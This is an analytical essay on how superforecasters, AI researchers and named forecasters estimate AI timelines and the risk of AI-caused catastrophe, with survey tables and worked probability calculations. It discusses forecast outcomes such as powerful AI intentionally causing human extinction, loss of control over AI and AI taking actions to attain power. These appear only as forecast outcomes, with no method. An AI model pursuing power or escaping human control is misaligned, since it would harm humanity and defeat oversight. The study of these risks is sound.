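The first five questions in the table were the best from the interviews, and the last two came from the forecasting websites. To these superforecasters, learning whether AI had caused mass deaths that nobody managed to stop was about 45 times as informative as learning whether machines had matched human intelligence. The second question would count cases such as AI systems freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

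Revenue is an exception because it measures commercial success rather than harm. Superforecasters underestimated how fast the leading AI companies' revenue would grow, so revenue may be one area where ordinary AI news has given them reason to worry more.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Both groups cared about concrete harm, but the experts put more weight than the superforecasters on whether AI was aligned. McCaslin and colleagues treat this difference as weak evidence because the samples were small. All the experts were also very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so the study can't separate the effects of forecasting skill and prior opinion.

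People may also be bad at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants in the 2023 project often said that particular policies would barely affect their risk estimates, yet some lowered their estimates within weeks because governments were paying more attention to AI. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe, given two AI disasters of increasing size, was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after an hour's. The institute never asked what participants would think if several cruxes came true together. AI's successes in mathematics, programming and forecasting might move a skeptic more in combination than the separate answers suggest.

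### Powerful AI and what follows from it

A simple calculation shows why evidence of AI's abilities had so little effect on the skeptics' estimates. If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the risk is the product of two probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe given powerful AI)

Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its probability of powerful AI gives the second factor:

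| By 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI | 90% | 88% |
| Catastrophe given powerful AI | 0.13% | 22.7% |

If everyone became certain that powerful AI was coming, the skeptics' risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13% and the concerned participants' from 20% to about 23%, so the gap in percentage points would grow slightly. Almost all of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, where the groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 170. This calculation is only illustrative, because it divides one group median by another.

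The skeptics also doubted that powerful AI would be widely used. They gave a median chance of 20.4% that it would be built by 2100 but not widely deployed, because of its cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The concerned participants gave 4%. Subtracting 20.4% from the skeptics' 90% chance that powerful AI would be built leaves about a 70% chance that it would be built and widely used. If they were certain of both, their estimate of catastrophe would rise to about 0.17%. The rapid spread of language models may have weakened this objection, but removing it entirely would change their estimate little.

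The calculation leaves out timing. If powerful AI arrived earlier, there would be more years before 2100 in which it could cause a catastrophe, so the skeptics' estimates could rise by more than the calculation suggests.

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes, and the answers show where the groups differed:

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
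| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI, or people using it, at least halves the population without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| AI is deployed and the typical country's well-being is above 8 out of 10 | 13.5% | 38% |
| AI is deployed and the typical country's well-being is between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |

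The two groups disagreed most about whether an AI would cause extinction on purpose, and much less about whether people would use AI to do it. The concerned participants also gave the best outcome in the table almost three times the probability that the skeptics did. They expected AI to change the world drastically, for better or worse, while the skeptics thought a middling outcome was more likely.

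The difficulty of killing everyone did not fully explain the disagreement. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median rose to 1%, while the concerned participants' was 32%.

Participants also disagreed about how likely rapid economic growth was and what it would mean for AI risk. The concerned participants gave a median chance of 43% that world output would reach 115% of its previous record in a single year by 2070. The skeptics' median was 2%, and every skeptic's estimate was below every concerned participant's. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would indicate greater risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. One concerned participant would raise their estimate of the risk to 60%, reasoning that AI that can transform the economy probably has much in common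 with AI that can destroy the world. Another would lower theirs to 1%, because the question excluded output from AI that humans didn't control, so growth that fast would suggest that people had kept AI under control.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, compared with 2450 for the median skeptic. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The question compared AI's power over humans with humans' power over other species in 2023. Some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

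The four-century gap seems strange given their agreement about powerful AI by 2100. Skeptics explained that an AI could outperform people in 95% of cognitive domains and still need them for many important tasks. They also expected robots to develop more slowly than software, and thought AI would need physical abilities to control resources. In follow-up interviews, two skeptics said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as humans do, because they expected limited gains from reading more text.

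Over longer periods the groups were much closer. The institute asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population, and very low well-being caused by AI:

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

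The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because each is a separate median. Rosenberg and colleagues take the results as evidence that the groups disagree partly about when harm will come. If the skeptics moved half of the 12% they assign to the next century into this one, their estimate for this century would rise from 7.6% to about 13.6%. But the outcomes include a surveillance state that makes people miserable, as well as human extinction, so the groups could agree about the whole set and still disagree about extinction, even over a thousand years.

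### Evidence about multi-step arguments

The institute's finding that concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments is the closest thing in the study to direct evidence for the disposition hypothesis. The researchers inferred this from written rationales, forum discussions, video calls and the final survey, rather than measuring it with a test or a questionnaire about reasoning. Three skeptics said in that survey that their main disagreement with the other side was about the many steps needed to get to extinction. One skeptic said on a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory".

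The answers about cruxes give some numerical support. One crux was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it. If there were, the concerned participants' median estimate would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' would stay at 0.1%. However, the concerned side would choose the experts who judged the solution, so the skeptics may have distrusted those experts as much as the theory.

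Both sides also used arguments with several steps. A concerned participant explained that skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. If there are four such steps, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Concerned participants tend to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are four of those, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a 34% risk. The results differ mainly because the two sides start from opposite assumptions about whether humanity survives by default.

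The study doesn't show whether this difference extends to other subjects. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to calling it a general difference in worldview before anyone has checked whether the concerned participants reason the same way about questions other than AI. Another reader suggested they may rely on long arguments only because they are predicting something unprecedented. The institute has suggested testing whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts.

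## Repeated surveys of AI researchers and open forecasting platforms

The adversarial collaboration of 2023 involved only 22 people. Hundreds of AI researchers answered a survey in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and thousands answered a nearly identical one in October 2023. Over those 14 months, the researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

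### Before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran both surveys. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more publication venues and wrote to around 20,000 people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results:

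| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Respondents who finished | 73% | 95% |
| 10% chance of human-level AI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of human-level AI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that AI could do every job | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean | 14% | 9% |
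| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

Human-level AI here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The 13-year change is striking because the same forecast had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. For the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing simple code, the expected date moved earlier by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI solved such a problem within three years.

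For the question about outcomes, respondents assumed that human-level AI will exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Expecting AI sooner need not change the answer, because the question assumes its arrival and sets no deadline. The question is close to asking for the probability of catastrophe given powerful AI, on which the skeptics and concerned participants of 2023 differed by a factor of about 170. ChatGPT and GPT-4 evidently led many researchers to expect advanced AI sooner, but there is no sign that the researchers came to see it as more dangerous once it arrived.

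The median could have stayed at 5% even if some estimates rose or fell, because people tend to answer in round numbers and many may choose 5%. The mean and the share giving at least 10% are more informative, and both fell. This drop in high answers resembles the results of the XPT and the adversarial collaboration, where the more worried side lowered its estimates. If doubters had been persuaded by seeing working language models, low answers should have become rarer instead.

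The fall from 48% to 38% is more than four times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance. Dropout is a more serious possibility, because over a quarter of the 2022 respondents never finished the survey and only 559 of the 738 answered the question about outcomes. If all 738 were meant to receive that question, the missing 179 could explain the whole fall only if about 7% of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 48% of those who answered.

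The wider choice of venues probably matters less. In 2023, researchers who had published at the two original conferences made up 58% of the sample, and their opinions were very similar to everyone else's. But the surveys are repeated cross-sections, so they can't show whether individual researchers became less worried or the field gained new members who were less worried to begin with.

### How much the wording matters

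The 2023 forecasts for AI doing every task and AI doing every job are 69 years apart, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. Respondents who got the question about jobs had to consider particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, before answering. This may have made full automation seem further away, but Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap.

A smaller wording change also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely human-level AI was within a given number of years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach a given probability. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. That difference is larger than the shift between the surveys. The shift still looks real, because even the 34-year estimate is shorter than the combined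 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The headline dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. If one person gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2047 and another gives it 20%, the average reaches 50% in 2047, although the first person expects it well before then and the second well after. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. AI Impacts' first report on the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave the date as 2059, a year earlier than the later paper.

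The questions about extinction have their own inconsistency. Besides the question about outcomes, each respondent in 2023 received one of three versions of a second question, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out:

| Event | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
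| The same as the first, within the next 100 years | 5% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, which makes it unlikely that the second group happened to be more worried. Mentioning a loss of control may have brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome easier to imagine. Each of the first two versions had the same median in 2022 as in the later survey, though only 149 people answered the first and 162 the second in 2022.

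The answer format also mattered. Kestin and Soares report that the mean answer to the first version in 2023 was 16.2%. When respondents had to divide 100% among five possible outcomes, the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%. The second question assumed that human-level AI would exist, which should have raised the estimate, if anything. Having to assign probabilities to four other outcomes probably lowered it.

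These effects make the level of the estimates unreliable, but they distort comparisons over time less, because AI Impacts asked almost the same questions in both years. A change from 5% to 10% between two differently worded surveys would mean little.

The phrase "extinction or disempowerment" is also ambiguous. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship run with AI could give a high probability without expecting anyone to die, and AI Impacts notes that some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction. The 5% is therefore not comparable with the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction by 2100.

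### Who answers

The response rate was 15%, so the results could overstate concern if worried researchers were more willing to take part. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view had been twice as likely to respond as everyone else, only about 41% of those contacted would have held it, and the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

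AI Impacts tried to prevent this by writing to each researcher individually, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paying respondents $50. Extinction first appeared on the third page of questions. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which means few can have left because of that page. Those who started nearly always finished, so few people quit out of disapproval.

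Some people refused because of the content. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons, and two of the 12 who replied said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. Twelve replies out of tens of thousands of invitations are too few to show how common this was.

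Known differences in response rates are less than twofold. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. Researchers who studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have made the results look less alarming.

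The best evidence against a large selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Among those who had at most discussed the topic a few times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People with so little interest in the topic probably didn't take the survey to raise an alarm about it.

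This also makes it hard to treat AI researchers as argument-driven forecasters. Someone who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines didn't reach 5% by working through premises like Carlsmith's. Some may have meant only that they couldn't rule the outcome out. Their estimates might also be as sensitive to question format as the public's were in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment.

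AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That is a good objection to treating every 5% as a rounding error, but it doesn't show that a respondent who had spent a minute on the question would give the same answer after seeing examples of rare events. AI Impacts also expects that, if more thought led to tiny numbers, those who had thought hardest about the subject would give the lowest estimates. Their estimates were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher, but that could be because people who already find a danger plausible have more reason to think about it.

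*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the survey Field uses to explain expert disagreement, has the same problem. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

### Opinions of the arguments themselves

In a few of AI Impacts' questions, respondents assess a theoretical argument, which comes closer to testing the disposition hypothesis. One such argument is that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance of being broadly correct both before ChatGPT's release, in 2016 and 2022, and after it, in 2023.

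Another question summarises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for rather than what they wanted. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Responses were similar in 2022, and respondents in both years rated the problem as more important than respondents in 2016 did. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority also rose mainly between 2016 and 2022, from 49% to 68%, and reached 70% in 2023.

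Most of this change in attitude therefore came before ChatGPT. Argument may not have been the only cause, since language models and other AI systems improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, and researchers saw those improvements before the public did. But in the year when AI gained wide public attention, researchers' views of the theoretical case for danger hardly changed, even though their timelines moved by more than a decade.

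The researchers also remained doubtful about one important part of that case. The 2023 survey listed 11 traits that some of the best AI systems might have in 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only one the median respondent considered less likely than not. Carlsmith's fourth premise depends on this trait, which means that many researchers who expected powerful AI soon may still have rejected his conclusion.

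None of these questions shows how respondents arrived at their probabilities. A researcher can agree that Russell identified an important problem and still base an estimate of extinction risk on a hunch or a colleague's number.

### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, which should show whether risk estimates changed in the second year after ChatGPT. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* in July 2025, and Grace replied that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts still described them as forthcoming after the paper on the 2023 survey appeared in a journal that October.

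A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own summary, answers that the survey "suggests not". This can be consistent with the 5% median, because someone can think extinction has a one-in-20 chance and still name misinformation first. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger on the list. The London survey's response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which was defending its own methods against the comparison.

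Smaller studies can reveal more about why researchers disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Both groups knew about the latest models, so a difference in access to concrete evidence doesn't obviously explain the split, though company researchers may have seen unreleased systems. Company researchers also work for firms whose prospects depend on rapid progress.

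In July 2026 several news outlets reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe within five years. The study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts considered 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) lists the highest estimates:

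| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 18% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% |

LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi study set a far lower threshold for catastrophe: a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale. A single very costly cyberattack could meet it. The same person could give both answers without contradiction, so the two studies don't show that experts became more worried in 2026.

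The separate estimates are also hard to combine into one figure. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap, since an AI with dangerous capabilities might cause harm through a cyberattack. With enough overlap, the overall probability could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate. The International Business Times also misreported a probability as a share of respondents, writing in its headline that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

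Separate surveys on the pace of AI development can easily look like a trend. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April that about four in ten researchers in the London survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

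Researchers may well have become more cautious by late 2026, after the events of that year, but the figures of 35%, 40% and more than 50% can't establish it, because each survey asked a different question and drew its own sample. Someone can object to developing AI as quickly as possible while being content with its current speed, and "slowing or stopping" covers more than a preference for slower progress. The figures also don't measure concern about extinction, because people also want to slow AI down to protect jobs or prevent misinformation.

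Kestin and Soares's survey of a Harvard audience is an extreme example of how much results can depend on who is asked. They adapted the first version of AI Impacts' question on extinction or disempowerment, adding that AI development would be "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median.

### Metaculus

Annual surveys can't show exactly when opinions changed, but people can revise their forecasts on Metaculus at any time. Grace and colleagues report that the median Metaculus date for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so the expected wait fell from about 16 years to about six. Two years without AGI should by themselves have pushed the date slightly later, because they ruled out the earliest possible dates. The forecasters must have taken the news of those years as strong evidence of faster progress, unless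 different people were forecasting by then.

Who takes part affects the median more on Metaculus than in a survey with a fixed invitation list, because people who expect AGI soon may be especially keen to join. The median can also move when some members stop updating their forecasts. Only a matched panel could distinguish these effects from real changes of mind.

People with forecasting experience were evidently not always slow to accept claims about AI. In 2023, Metaculus gave 2039 as the date for advanced AI and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043, while AI researchers gave 2047. The XPT's superforecasters had given 2060 the year before. These forecasts used different definitions of advanced AI, so their exact order means little.

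Public platforms are less useful for estimates of extinction. On a question about whether AI will wipe out humanity, a forecaster who answers 0% can never lose points, because nobody would be left to do the scoring, and one who answers 20% can only score worse by comparison. An AI catastrophe short of extinction would leave people to settle the question, but anyone forecasting for 2100 would wait as long for a reward as in the XPT. Members therefore have much less reason to be accurate about catastrophe than about next year's test scores.

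## How named forecasters changed their public estimates

Individual forecasters often explain why they changed their estimates, and a group's median doesn't show those reasons. Under the disposition hypothesis, people who argue for AI risk from theory should have kept their estimates fairly steady as AI improved, because they already expected it to improve. But some of the forecasters best known for detailed arguments moved their timelines later during 2025 and much earlier during 2026. Changes in their estimates of catastrophe are harder to track because few of them have published comparable figures at two dates.

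### How the forecasters reason

Whether a forecaster counts as argument-driven has to depend on how they reach their estimates, because using a high estimate of risk as the criterion would make the test circular.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and then improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. It lists trend extrapolation, war games and expert feedback among its methods. Kokotajlo's forecast is argument-based because it depends on a chain of steps that nobody has yet observed, but he gets many of its dates by extending measured trends.

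Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, started from a different method, the outside view, in which he judged a claim by the kind of people who made it. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety tended to favour them. He later built detailed models of AI progress with Kokotajlo, so he doesn't belong in either group for the whole period.

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. He extrapolates the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, then reasons about how much further AI must improve to automate research. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He reasons from how companies train AI to what goals a trained system might have.

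Sentinel, which monitors global catastrophic risks, is the closest group here to a team of superforecasters. It recruits its forecasters from Samotsvety, whose members were selected for their accuracy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptics who reason about AI's effects from how earlier technologies spread, but they reject both base rates and deduction as ways to estimate existential risk.

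Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known advocate of the theoretical case for AI risk, but his published statements don't include a comparable series of estimates. On the website for his book with Nate Soares, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* lists the date among the "hard calls" they don't claim to be able to make. He also co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which calls human extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. This conditional claim includes no number or deadline.

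### The estimates

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **AGI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

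| Forecaster | Timeline | Risk | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI, median: 2027 (December 2022), 2028 (April 2025), December 2030 (January 2026) | — | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder, median: late 2029 (January 2026), mid-2028 (April), November 2027 (August) | — | Coding agents improved faster than he expected |
| Lifland | AGI, median: 2050 (July 2022), 2038 (January 2024), 2031 (April 2025), January 2035 (January 2026) | — | Surprising test scores; later, corrections to his models |
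| Lifland | Automated coder, median: early 2032 (January 2026), mid-2030 (April), January 2030 (August) | — | Coding agents improved faster than he expected |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher: even odds before 2029 for Kokotajlo (August 2026), likely in 2027 for all six authors (November) | — | METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029: 25% (early 2025), 15% (after GPT-5) | — | No large jump in ability during 2025 |
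| Carlsmith | — | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070: 5% (2021), more than 10% (May 2022) | — |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown: about one in three (November 2026) | Loss of control within a year: 4% (September 2026), nearer 10% than 1% (November) | AI's results in mathematics and METR's estimate |
| Sentinel | Superintelligence, median: 2031, then about 2028 (November 2026) | — | — |
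| Narayanan and Kapoor | Effects spread over decades (2025); abilities improve fast but institutions set the pace (2026) | Reject such estimates as unreliable (2024) | Organisations change slowly |

### Two forecasters who converged

Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2029 in early 2022, and Lifland's was 2050 in July of that year. By April 2025, their medians were 2028 and 2031. The gap had shrunk from 21 years to three, almost entirely because Lifland moved his estimate earlier. The disposition hypothesis predicts this if Lifland had trusted the argument less than Kokotajlo had.

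Lifland also changed his estimates partly because AI progressed faster than he expected. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026), he and Kokotajlo reconstruct their past estimates. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 after realising that he had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU tests. He no longer remembers exactly why he then moved to 2038, but thinks it was probably because of faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4. He also mentions reflecting on AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's earlier change of mind. He attributes part of his next move, to 2035, to spending time around people with shorter timelines. By then he was also working with Kokotajlo, so their estimates may have converged partly because of shared arguments or social influence rather than what AI could do.

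Kokotajlo's largest change came before ChatGPT. His median date was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. The first two dates are rough because he had given only a probability of human-level AI by 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. His estimates then stayed within a few years of 2030 until 2026. He expected AGI in about four and a half years in December 2022, and in about five years in January 2026.

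### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

Kokotajlo moved his estimate from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work. Kokotajlo suspected he found the argument convincing partly because companies had been getting smaller gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

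Later that year, the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model as the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable parts of their scenario was about 65% as fast as predicted.

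Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reversed direction within months. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the estimated arrival of an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. One reason was that Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from tasks that take a human three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the estimate forward by about six months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings). The choice of one year rather than three is largely a judgement, whereas the doubling time comes from data. The revision fits Todd's later finding that most forecasters underestimated progress in this period.

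In August 2026 the group added another way of forecasting the automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how much faster engineers work with AI. If they work *u* times as fast, the model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thought *u* was 2, would double its excess over 1 every five months, and would have to reach 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes:

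log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That gives May 2028. If the doubling time were six weeks shorter, at three and a half months, the date would be six months earlier, in November 2027. The forecasters derived the shorter figure from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, as the forecasters acknowledge, but this affects the growth rate only if the bias has changed.

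Extrapolations based on time horizons, engineers' speed and company revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes in a footnote that the forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing beliefs when they chose their parameters. The three forecasters also still differed considerably. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo's equivalent date was April 2030.

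The largest surprise came in November, when METR, reporting from inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. All six authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and their estimates for AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

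People who had written a detailed story about AI accelerating AI research had accepted the mechanism years before. But they had recently lowered their estimate of its strength, so they were surprised by evidence that it was happening. A forecaster can accept an argument about what will happen and still may have to make large revisions to how soon or how fast they expect it.

The evidence is uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, and with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026), who covers AI developments in detail, agreed with the direction of the change but still put the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%. Mowshowitz also thought many people were belatedly correcting for what Anthropic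 and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace. An outside estimate is still better evidence than a company's claims about itself, so waiting for METR was not necessarily a mistake.

### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Greenblatt had thought it plausible that AI would improve unusually fast in 2025, with models completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by the middle of the year. It didn't, so he moved his estimates to later dates. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, but that none of the larger training runs had produced a big jump.

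He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His odds fell from 1:3 to about 1:6, the change that would follow from evidence about half as likely under very short timelines as under longer ones. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because steady progress also made an early plateau less likely.

A reader told him that he might be inferring too much from one release, because OpenAI could have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. In that case, GPT-5 would show little about the limits of the technology.

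Greenblatt and Kokotajlo drew different conclusions from the same METR data. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that the time horizon would start growing much faster before AI could reliably do month-long tasks, and he reported Kokotajlo's estimate as about 35%. Greenblatt also expected AI to automate research engineering about two years after it mastered such tasks in tests. Both questions concern stages that AI had not reached, so measurements of current models left much room for disagreement.

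*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that by August 2026 Greenblatt privately estimated that AI was making research staff 1.7 times as productive. This estimate covers AI's effect at the time and doesn't show how he would have revised his dates.

### Estimates of the danger

Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe is the clearest example of an argument-based risk estimate that rose, but it had risen above 10% by May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT and its successors can't have caused the increase. Certainty that powerful AI was coming by 2070 would have raised his estimate to only about 8%, so he must have raised at least one later probability in his argument or put less trust in multiplying the probabilities together.

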